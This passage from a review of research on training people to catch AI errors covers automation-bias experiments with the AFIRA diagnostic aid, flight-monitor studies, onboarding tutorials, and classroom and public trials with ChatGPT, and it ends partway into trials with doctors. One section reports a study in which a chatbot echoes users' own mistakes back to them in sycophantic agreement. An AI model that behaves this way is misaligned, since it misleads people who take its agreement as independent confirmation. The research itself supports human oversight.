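### Practising on missed alarms

In an early experiment with 24 participants, the Berlin group showed some trainees wrong diagnoses from AFIRA and only told the others that it could fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. However, they looked at the readings no more often than the others when AFIRA was not giving a diagnosis. Only five participants, about a fifth, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show whether the extra checking prevented errors.

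In 2008 Bahner and colleagues published the complementary experiment, in which the training included missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with AFIRA for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned all the students that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it.

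During practice, AFIRA caught all ten faults for half of the students and missed two for the other half. Students in this second, exposed group wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done. This feedback matters because a trainee who overlooks an error may learn nothing from it unless someone points it out.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The exposed students were more watchful even before AFIRA's first failure in the test, opening about 19 readings a minute while nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 in the group that had only received the warning.

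At the first missed alarm, eight of the ten people in the warned-only group (80%) failed to notice the fault before it became critical, compared with two of the eleven in the exposed group (18.2%). The effect is large and statistically significant, but it comes from about 20 students.

At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. Most of the warned-only students had just overlooked a fault, and that experience seems to have helped them as much as training had helped the others. The trained students had the advantage of getting their first lesson during practice, which would matter a great deal on a real spacecraft, where the first missed fault could be fatal. People can also learn from their errors at work only if they find out about them. In AutoCAMS, an untreated fault soon pushes the readings out of range, but a wrong sentence in a report may never be noticed.

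The exposure did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When AFIRA misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. AFIRA had already missed two alarms during the test, but these recent failures did not protect most students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting earlier diagnoses.

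Checking more helped. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for students who missed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

The two experiments suggest that exposure to a system's errors helps people only with the kind of failure they have practised on. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses, and missed alarms led them to watch for missed alarms. This is reasonable, because an aid that misses alarms may still give correct diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail.

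That is manageable for AFIRA, which has two main functions to check, but much harder for a chatbot. A chatbot can invent a reference, get a sum wrong or overlook a fact in a patient's file. If the Berlin result carries over, a trainee who practises only on invented references will check references more carefully but still miss an infection in the file that makes a treatment dangerous. It is not known how finely people distinguish between kinds of chatbot error. They might treat all factual errors as one kind, in which case practising on a few well-chosen examples would help considerably.

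### How long the effect of one failure lasts

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether one early failure still protects people after a long run of correct diagnoses. They recruited 88 engineering students, who all used the most automated version of AFIRA. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, that only students who passed a test of manual fault-finding took part. The experimenters again warned everyone to cross-check every diagnosis.

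Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. AFIRA then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving every student a wrong diagnosis at the end. Each of the four groups had 22 students, and the table shows how many in each followed that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure at the start | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
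| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, one early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. This is the best evidence in the AutoCAMS studies that exposure to failures reduces errors as well as increasing checking. But nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with two who had. The benefit may have faded, or the groups may have been too small to show it.

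Manzey and colleagues believe the effect lasted, and the logs reasonably support this. In the long sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time. The first group's trust in AFIRA fell sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. A trainer relying on a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson had worn off, even though the students were still checking.

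The researchers expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but it had no significant effect on commission errors. This is weak evidence against their prediction, since two hours is a short time to become complacent.

 Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects develop over months and years.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Some people check a wrong diagnosis and still accept it. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students worked either by hand or with one of three versions of AFIRA. Eighteen followed AFIRA's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than usual, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they did when AFIRA was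 right.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected AFIRA's last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked enough. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

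Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students may instead have taken in the readings but misremembered them after accepting the diagnosis. The timings from the first experiment count against this, because a student who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. Still, the evidence comes from only a few people.

If the effect is real, counting people's checks is an unreliable way to train or audit them. A lawyer can open all 12 cases cited in a draft without reading any of them properly, and the log would still record 12 checks. Trainers could instead ask people to summarise a source in writing before deciding whether it supports the AI's claim, which takes longer but is difficult to do without reading the source.

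### Explaining errors instead of practising on them

Exposing trainees to failures takes hours and requires a system that can be made to fail on demand. Explaining to people what errors they are likely to make would be much easier. The psychologist Linda Skitka tested this approach in work for NASA with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher on automation in aviation.

Skitka's *Automation* reports experiments in which students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. An automated monitor announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the monitor was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could check any instruction at a glance.

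In the first study, students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. Students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it, which is a reason to doubt that a course can prevent over-reliance just by making people more sceptical.

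For the second study, Skitka recruited 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the monitor's instructions against the map and gauges, and others were told that they had to. Another group also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. In addition, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

The explanation reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. Telling students that they must check had no significant effect (3.31), and neither did the word "Verify" or the presence of a second person. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Even with the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the evidence against each one was on their screen.

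The participants were students, so the result may not apply to aircrews. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA of two-pilot crews, in which automation bias also persisted. That study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether a second pilot helps.

An explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while practice on missed alarms in AutoCAMS did the reverse. This may be because an instruction from the monitor gives people an obvious moment to check, whereas they have to keep looking without a prompt to catch an event the monitor misses. Understanding the problem may be enough in the first case, while the second may require a habit that people acquire only by making the mistake themselves. This is speculation, because the two experiments used different tasks and neither compared explanation with practice.

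### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." That last claim is easy to quote against any proposal to train people who oversee AI, so it is worth comparing with the experiments.

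| Experiment | Training | Error in the test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Two missed alarms | Overlooking the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Two missed alarms | Following a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues | One wrong diagnosis | Following a later wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Skitka | Explanation of both errors | Following wrong instructions | 64% | 43% |
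| Skitka | Order to check | Following wrong instructions | 64% | 55% (not significant) |

The claim is right only if "prevented" means eliminated rather than reduced. Some people still made errors after every kind of training, but two of the experiments found large reductions and a third found a moderate one. Two of these results were published before the review. Bahner and colleagues published theirs in 2008, and Skitka's experiment with crews appeared in the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000).

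The evidence supports the claim more strongly for instructions than for training. All students in the AutoCAMS experiments were warned and instructed to cross-check, yet most of Bahner and colleagues' warned-only group still overlooked the first missed alarm. Skitka's order to check also made no significant difference. Many workplace policies consist of little more than a reminder to verify AI outputs, and these results give no reason to expect such reminders to help much.

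Manzey seems to hold a more moderate view than the sentence in the abstract. In 2012, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may effectively counter automation bias, and they cited the 2010 review when recommending it for training. A fairer claim would be that warnings do little, but practising on a system's failures can substantially reduce the errors people have practised on.

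There are still good reasons not to expect such large effects from a course on AI. The Berlin students had spent hours learning to find faults by hand, and in AutoCAMS the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. People who cannot do the task themselves, or have nothing reliable to compare the output with, may become more suspicious without catching more errors. The published results also focus on missed errors and the amount of checking, and don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. The increase in checking suggests that students did not just reject diagnoses more readily, but rates for both kinds of mistake would be better evidence.

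### Tutorials about one model's failures

AutoCAMS trainees learned that an aid could fail, and had to work out for themselves when to doubt it. Computer scientists have tried a more precise approach, called onboarding, in which a program finds the cases where a particular AI model does badly and builds a tutorial around them.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed one such method in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category. Before working with it, the user goes through a set of chosen examples, making a decision on each with the model's help and then receiving feedback. Choosing the examples is difficult because users can't be expected to go through thousands of them.

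To choose well, the program needs a theory of what people learn from an example. Mozannar and colleagues assume that people start with some general habit, such as trusting the model on everything, and that each example changes the habit only for similar cases:

- If a new case is close enough to an example from the tutorial, the person does what was right in that example.
- Otherwise, the person follows their original habit.

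This is a nearest-neighbour rule, in which the most similar past example determines the decision on a new case. A program can use this rule to predict which cases a person will leave to the model after any tutorial, and therefore how many mistakes the two will make together. It can then search for the small set of examples that leads to the fewest mistakes.

In an invented example, a travel agent uses an AI model to answer customers' questions and at first trusts every answer. The agency has a record of 1,000 past questions. On the 100 about visas, the model got 40 wrong, while the agent alone would get 10 wrong. On the 50 about rail strikes, the model got 25 wrong and the agent would get 22 wrong. On the other 850, the model got 30 wrong and the agent would get 90 wrong.

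If the agent always trusts the model, she makes 95 mistakes. An example that teaches her to answer visa questions herself prevents 30 of them, while one about rail strikes prevents only three. The visa example should therefore come first, even though the model is wrong more often about strikes. A good tutorial concentrates on cases where the person does better than the model, which may not be the cases where the model does worst.

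The learner also has to draw the right lesson. If the agent concludes from the visa example that the model is bad at all questions about foreign countries, she will start overruling it where it is better than she is. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers, about half of those who took the tutorial identified where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved. These people may have been more able or more attentive to begin with, in which case comparing them with the rest would exaggerate the tutorial's effect.

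One remedy is to describe the pattern in words instead of leaving people to infer it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines this approach for large language models, where a complete onboarding method from 2023 had failed. Its user study tested whether people could predict when a model would fail on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. After the teaching, they predicted failures more accurately in 10 subjects and less accurately in 4.

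The results are mixed, and the paper suggests that people find it hard to match a question to a description of the model's failures. A description such as "questions that need several steps of reasoning" can sound clear but be hard to apply, because users may not know whether a question fits it until they have solved it. People who match questions badly will distrust good answers and accept bad ones, and could end up worse off than if they had learned nothing.

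The paper also argues for measuring how well people predict errors instead of their joint accuracy with the model. This makes sense for evaluating a tutorial, because a person may correctly predict that the model will get a physics question wrong but be unable to answer it either. Joint accuracy then does not improve even though the teaching worked. An employer, however, cares about the final answers, so a tutorial that teaches people to predict errors they cannot fix is useful to the employer only if they can pass those cases to someone else.

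### What happens when the model is updated

A tutorial about one model's failures can become harmful when the model changes. Suppose an update reduces the travel model's mistakes on visa questions from 40 in 100 to 4. The agent, who gets 10 in 100 wrong, still answers these questions herself because of the tutorial. Doing so used to prevent 30 mistakes per 100 questions, but now it adds 6. The new model may also have started to misreport baggage rules, which the tutorial didn't cover.

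She is unlikely to discover this herself, because someone who no longer uses the model's visa answers does not see them improve. After a single failure in AutoCAMS, people kept checking carefully through 20 correct diagnoses. The same persistence would be a disadvantage for someone who had learned to overrule a model that has since become more accurate than they are.

Keeping a tutorial current means testing each new model on the same kinds of cases, comparing its errors with users' errors, and telling users which old lessons to drop. An agency with a good record of past questions could do the first two quickly. Retraining staff takes longer, and vendors may update a chatbot several times a year.

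A habit of checking stays useful longer than a list of weaknesses. If the agent had learned to compare visa answers with the embassy's website, she would have made some unnecessary checks after the update but no extra mistakes. She still would not have learned to check baggage rules, so the training examples need to change when the model starts failing in new ways.

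## Experiments with students and the public

Students in the simulator experiments spent hours learning to find faults by hand before anyone tested their judgement. People who use chatbots at school or at home get much less preparation, often just a page to read or a short video. Most experiments with students and the public have therefore tested short lessons, and the results are mixed.

### Reading about ChatGPT

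*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested the kind of text a school might hand out. Final-year pupils from ten Estonian schools read about ChatGPT online and then solved eight maths puzzles with its help. One group, chosen at random, read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, with screenshots of its mistakes and advice on using it wisely. The other group read only a general introduction. Pupils took an average of 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction.

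The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger than those in the study, so they needed careful reasoning but no advanced maths. Each puzzle appeared with a screenshot of a real answer from GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Pupils in the study either used ChatGPT's answer or chose from four others.

Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and this difference was significant. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) can be calculated from these averages, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit.

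| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Mistaken decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Full text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 3.4 |

Puppart and Aru do not report the figures in the last three columns, which are calculated from the group averages. Taken at face value, these figures show that the text made pupils more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

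The experiment had only 36 pupils, 19 with the full text and 17 without. Each pupil saw four wrong answers, so one changed decision moves that pupil's rate by 25 percentage points. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the text's effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The text may therefore have reduced over-reliance considerably or increased it, and the lower d′ could easily be due to chance. The increase in rejected right answers is better supported, but its interval is also wide, from about 2 points to 33.

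The researchers also excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. This removed careless readers from the trained group only, which should have made the text look more effective than it was.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils generally averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. This objection is weak because over-reliance did fall slightly and, with so few pupils, the data are compatible with a much larger fall.

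One puzzle shows why rejecting an answer was of little use. Tiit believes his clock is five minutes fast, but it is really ten minutes slow. Leo believes his clock is ten minutes slow, but it is really five minutes fast. When Tiit thinks it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, so the real time is 12:15. Leo's clock shows 12:20, so he thinks it is 12:30. ChatGPT made its mistake at the first step, where it said Tiit's clock showed 11:55. Half of the 36 pupils accepted its answer, and only one of the 18 who rejected it chose 12:30.

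Across the four puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, pupils rejected its answer 69 times and then chose the right one in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. When ChatGPT was right, rejecting its answer guaranteed a mistake, because the researchers had removed that answer from the alternatives. In these conditions, a lesson that only makes pupils more suspicious will lower their marks.

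Thinking for longer did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as evidence that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But pupils who spent more time on its right answers also rejected more of them, so pupils may simply have taken longer when they felt doubtful.

The pupils' own reports were more favorable to the text. Those who had read it reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely than the other group reported.

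### Practising in a workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a longer lesson with more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and judged the result. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the group revised the prompt or asked another question.

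Two days later, the pupils worked through six science exercises with a chatbot. The workshop had not covered these exercises, so pupils had to apply what they had learned to a new subject. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, but three of the six prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed. To give an invented example, if an exercise asked why an egg floats in salt water, an underspecified prompt might ask only why things float. The pupils did not know that some prompts were deliberately poor.

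Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They also accepted fewer of the good prompts, 74.4% compared with 79.2%. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group. Neither of these last two differences was significant. The workshop may have improved pupils' discernment, but the figures are also compatible with it having made them more reluctant to accept prompts of either kind.

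The effect on follow-up questions was larger. Among pupils who had accepted an underspecified prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Follow-up questions are useful because they give the user another chance to get a good answer after a poor prompt. They are also less risky than rejecting an answer outright, since an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds.

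The workshop also seems to have affected how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. When pupils used the suggested prompts, the workshop group's opinions of whether the answers were correct matched the quality of the prompts more closely than the other group's did. This is the study's nearest measure of appropriate reliance. The workshop group's own written answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for pupils without the workshop.

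These comparisons are less reliable than those from a randomised trial because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. They also exclude 46 of the 162 pupils who initially took part, because 27 attended the workshop but missed the test and another 19 did not finish all six exercises. That left 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 controls.

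The 27 absences may have biased the comparison less than it seems. Control pupils who missed the test presumably never joined the study, so absence would have reduced both groups. But workshop pupils had to attend twice, which may have left a slightly more diligent group. The groups differed by only one mark out of 20, so even a small imbalance would matter.

The study's workshop taught pupils to ask whether an answer does what they wanted. That could help them notice an answer about the wrong kind of water, but they would probably miss an invented measurement in an otherwise relevant answer. The study did not test whether pupils check facts against outside sources or notice when a chatbot is just agreeing with them.

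The Estonian and French studies do not establish that practice works and reading does not. The French lesson was also nearly 30 times as long, and participants could do well in the French test by asking more questions, while the Estonian pupils had to solve a puzzle themselves. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to two hours of reading or two hours of practice and give everyone the same test.

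### Deciding what to ask

People can also avoid some bad outputs by not asking certain questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with Australian adults who used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation of less than four minutes about asking ChatGPT health questions, and another looked at seven images with the same content. A control group saw official advice on healthy eating. Afterwards, the 592 people in the analysis rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

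The lesson distinguished general questions such as "What is gout?" from personal ones such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for it. For personal questions, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. For general questions, it was about 3.9 in all three groups.

Encouragingly, people became more cautious about risky questions without giving up on harmless ones. Their trust in ChatGPT also fell, so measuring only trust could have made this look like general suspicion. The rule is easy to apply because users can tell a general question from a personal one before the chatbot answers. The distinction is also sensible because chatbots are prone to contextual errors on personal questions.

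But the outcome was what people said they intended to do, a few minutes after a lesson whose images included examples of questions to try and to avoid. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions. Participants also never saw a chatbot's answer, so the trial doesn't show whether someone who asks about the uncle anyway would notice bad advice. Nor did it measure what people would do instead of asking ChatGPT. Avoiding the chatbot is an improvement if they call a doctor, but not if they ignore a worrying symptom.

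### Getting better answers

Training can change the outputs people receive, because users partly determine what a chatbot writes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied this with 60 people who ranked items by importance in survival exercises. Participants made their own ranking, discussed the problem with an AI assistant, and then made a final decision. They did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts, which was either general or focused on chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

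After the training, the AI repeated fewer of the users' mistakes in its advice, but some still spread through the conversation. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that better prompting and AI literacy may not be enough to give people independent advice, and that the systems themselves need to change.

This result suggests that when users do the exercise of answering before they see the AI's answer, they should leave their own answer out of the prompt. Otherwise the chatbot may just repeat it, and they will take the agreement as confirmation.

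Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested advice on how to use a chatbot in a course where grades were at stake. He built the chatbot from the materials of an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two randomised trials with students on the course. Before the midterm, some students received emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, a new random selection received three emails about how to use it. In the first, he asked students to have the chatbot tutor them without giving away the answer, and in the second, to have it set practice questions and correct their work.

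The third email, on verification, contained a prompt that told the chatbot to solve an exercise and then check its own solution by stating the assumptions, listing common mistakes, judging whether the sign and size of the result made sense, and identifying anything that might be wrong. These are good checks, but students would learn more if they did them themselves before seeing the chatbot's version.

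The emails about how to use the chatbot raised final exam results by about 0.22 standard deviations among 289 students. The pass rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the control group's 65%. Earlier emails encouraging students to use the chatbot had no detectable effect on midterm results. Each set of emails increased the share of students who used the chatbot by about 11 percentage points, so extra use alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But the final exam mattered more for students' progress, which may have made them more willing to follow advice.

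The trial did not measure whether students checked the chatbot's answers or accepted wrong ones. It tested the three emails only as a package, so it cannot show whether the one on verification had any effect. Any benefit for judging AI outputs is indirect, through the subject knowledge students gained.

### Why some short lessons worked

Puppart and Aru report that a short text reduced over-reliance in two earlier experiments. In 2021, Chiang and Yin warned participants that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data, and over-reliance fell. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel tested a five-minute text on AI literacy, which reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Better discernment should produce this pattern, which is almost the opposite of the Estonian result.

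| Training | Length | Practice | Delay before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Morrill and Noetel | 5 minutes | No | Not given by Puppart and Aru | Less over-reliance and less under-reliance |
| Text, Puppart and Aru | 4 minutes | No | None | More under-reliance, no clear change in over-reliance |
| Animation, Ayre and colleagues | 4 minutes | No | None | Lower intention to ask risky questions |
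| Emails, Gallegos | Three messages | Suggested exercises | One to two days | Better exam results |
| Workshop, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | 2 hours | Yes | Two days | More follow-up questions, fewer poor prompts accepted |

The two texts in the table took about the same time to read and neither included practice, so neither the amount of training nor practice can explain the difference in their results. The results for the other forms of training are hard to compare because each study measured something different.

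A more promising explanation for Chiang and Yin's result is that they warned people when to be suspicious, whereas the Estonian text described weaknesses that could have affected any of the eight puzzles. Ayre and colleagues taught people a rule for telling risky questions from safer ones, and their lesson also had a selective effect.

The type of AI may also matter. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and that people may trust ChatGPT differently. In their experiment, ChatGPT also wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first. Pupils had to find the faulty step in an explanation that seemed to make sense. This is harder than deciding whether to follow a recommendation given without reasons, and a general warning does little to help.

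It is also quite possible that the studies do not disagree. An experiment with 36 people will often miss a real effect, and the Estonian data are compatible with a substantial reduction in over-reliance. A larger trial of the same text would be more informative than more theories about why the text failed.

Researchers have also tested different ways of presenting an AI's error rate in a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* randomly divided 175 university students into three groups, who classified tissue samples for an invented disease. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the third no figure. The study reports that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The first two groups received the same information in different words, so comparing them can separate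 the effect of a warning from that of knowing the error rate.

People may also need the reminder while they work. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations in the ordinary version of a task, but 39.7% in a version with a reflection step. They still often followed its correct recommendations. The reflection step was part of the task, so the result does not show that students would reflect on their own.

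Several of these studies also rely on people's descriptions of their own abilities, which are poor evidence of judgement. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) examines whether a training exercise in which people play the role of a language model as it learns affects how AI persuades them. In its questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I realize if AI is influencing me in my everyday decisions." Nobody can answer that reliably, because people do not know about influence they failed to notice. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their knowledge and attitudes about AI had almost no correlation with their scores in the exercises (r = 0.01).

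### Spotting AI-made faces

Research on AI-generated faces tests more clearly whether short training improves discernment, because every image has a known origin and participants can judge dozens of them. Spotting a generated face is a different skill from judging whether an answer is correct, but the same problem of increased suspicion arises.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues randomly divided 184 people into two groups. Everyone classified 32 faces, half of them real and half synthetic. Midway through, one group learned to examine a face region by region and to look for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin. The control group took a break. After the training, the trained group generally did better because they caught more synthetic faces, but they also mistook more real faces for synthetic ones than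 the control group did.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a training session of about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in example images, including a face with a tooth in the middle, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. In one experiment, people judged single faces. In another, they saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, a design that can rule out suspicion as the explanation for any improvement.

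Trained people were better than untrained people at identifying synthetic faces in both experiments. The first test showed single faces. The second showed pairs in which exactly one face was synthetic, so becoming more suspicious of every face would not help. Training was associated with better results both for people with ordinary face recognition and for super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at it. Without training, ordinary participants did worse than chance, and they identified only about 30% of the synthetic faces when shown single faces.

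The result is good evidence that a few minutes of training can improve discernment. It is not conclusive, because Gray and colleagues recruited separate samples for the trained and untrained conditions instead of dividing one sample at random. They also describe mixed results in earlier work. One study found an improvement of about 10%, while another found no significant benefit from any of three training methods.

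Training may work well for synthetic faces because they can contain visible signs that they were generated, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines will need to be revised as image generators change.

The side-by-side test could still be useful for research on chatbots. Researchers could show people two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and ask them to choose the right one. If training improved their choices, greater suspicion of AI answers in general could not be the reason. Researchers would also need to test people on single answers, because ordinary users rarely see a right answer next to a wrong one.

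### Whether the skill lasts

The Estonian and Australian experiments tested people immediately, and the French pupils took their test after two days, so these studies don't show whether people remember the training a week later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for longer, but it studied how they judge news rather than chatbots.

Participants attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each, they first rated four headline-image pairs, two real and two fake, without help. They then discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and could change their ratings. Finally, they rated new pairs alone. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not build a lasting ability to recognise it.

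The final test in each session had only four new pairs, so it gives a rough measure of any one person's skill. Still, the result is plausible, because if the chatbot works out why a headline is false, the person may remember the verdict without learning how to reach it. In MIT News, Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, warns that people who delegate their thinking do not get better at that kind of problem-solving.

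Teachers often use fading, which means giving learners a lot of help at first and gradually withdrawing it. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial of this method with 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. The students learned a procedure for making career decisions called TRACE, in which they identified the decision, reviewed the evidence, compared the alternatives, clarified their criteria, and then acted and updated their view. The instructions were detailed at first and were reduced to a cue by the end of four weekly 45-minute sessions.

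The trial had four groups of students: those who used both AI and TRACE, those who used only AI, those who used only TRACE, and those who used neither. Five days after an assessment with support, they took a test without AI or TRACE. They later took another unaided test to measure retention. Data collection ended on 10 May, less than six weeks after the training ended, so even the delayed test measured retention over a fairly short period.

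A separate test measured appropriate reliance. Students received ten pieces of AI advice, some correct and some flawed. The flaws included factual errors, missing constraints and advice that did not fit the person's values. For instance, an AI might recommend a job in another city to someone who has to stay near a sick parent. Students got credit for an item only if they took a suitable action, reached a suitable final judgement and explained it adequately, which made it hard to score well through suspicion alone.

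The registry entry describes this careful design but gives no results. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, after it had finished. According to the entry, an internal plan specified the two main outcomes, and the scoring keys were final before recruitment. But there is no public record from before the trial, so outsiders cannot confirm that the researchers chose those outcomes before seeing the data.

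The 480 students also provide less evidence than 480 individually randomised students would, because the researchers randomised whole classes, with only six in each group. Classmates share lessons and influence each other, so their results are not independent. Each of the six teachers taught one class in every condition, which prevents a particularly good teacher from giving one method an advantage, but a teacher could have carried parts of TRACE over into the other classes.

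Dropout also differed between the groups. Of the 120 students trained with AI and TRACE, 6 were missing from the test of appropriate reliance, compared with 17 of the 120 trained with AI alone. If the missing students were mostly weak, their absence raised the AI-only group's average and made TRACE look less effective than it was. If they were mostly strong, it had the opposite effect.

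## Trials with doctors

Trials with doctors are a fairer test of whether teaching people about AI helps them deal with its mistakes, because a doctor who rejects a chatbot's diagnosis can usually propose another. Most of the Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers could not solve the puzzle themselves. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan ran two trials with doctors who had taken a long course on language models. One tested whether ChatGPT improved their diagnoses, and the other whether they would follow it when it was wrong.

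### Trained doctors with and without ChatGPT

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of whether ChatGPT helped doctors diagnose written cases. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed doctors to work with or without ChatGPT. Both groups could use conventional resources and had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

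Everyone in both groups had already taken the course. According to a statement from LUMS, it lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. The trial's public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least 10 hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating outputs.

For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for each part, so a doctor could choose the wrong disease and still earn a fair score for sensible reasoning.

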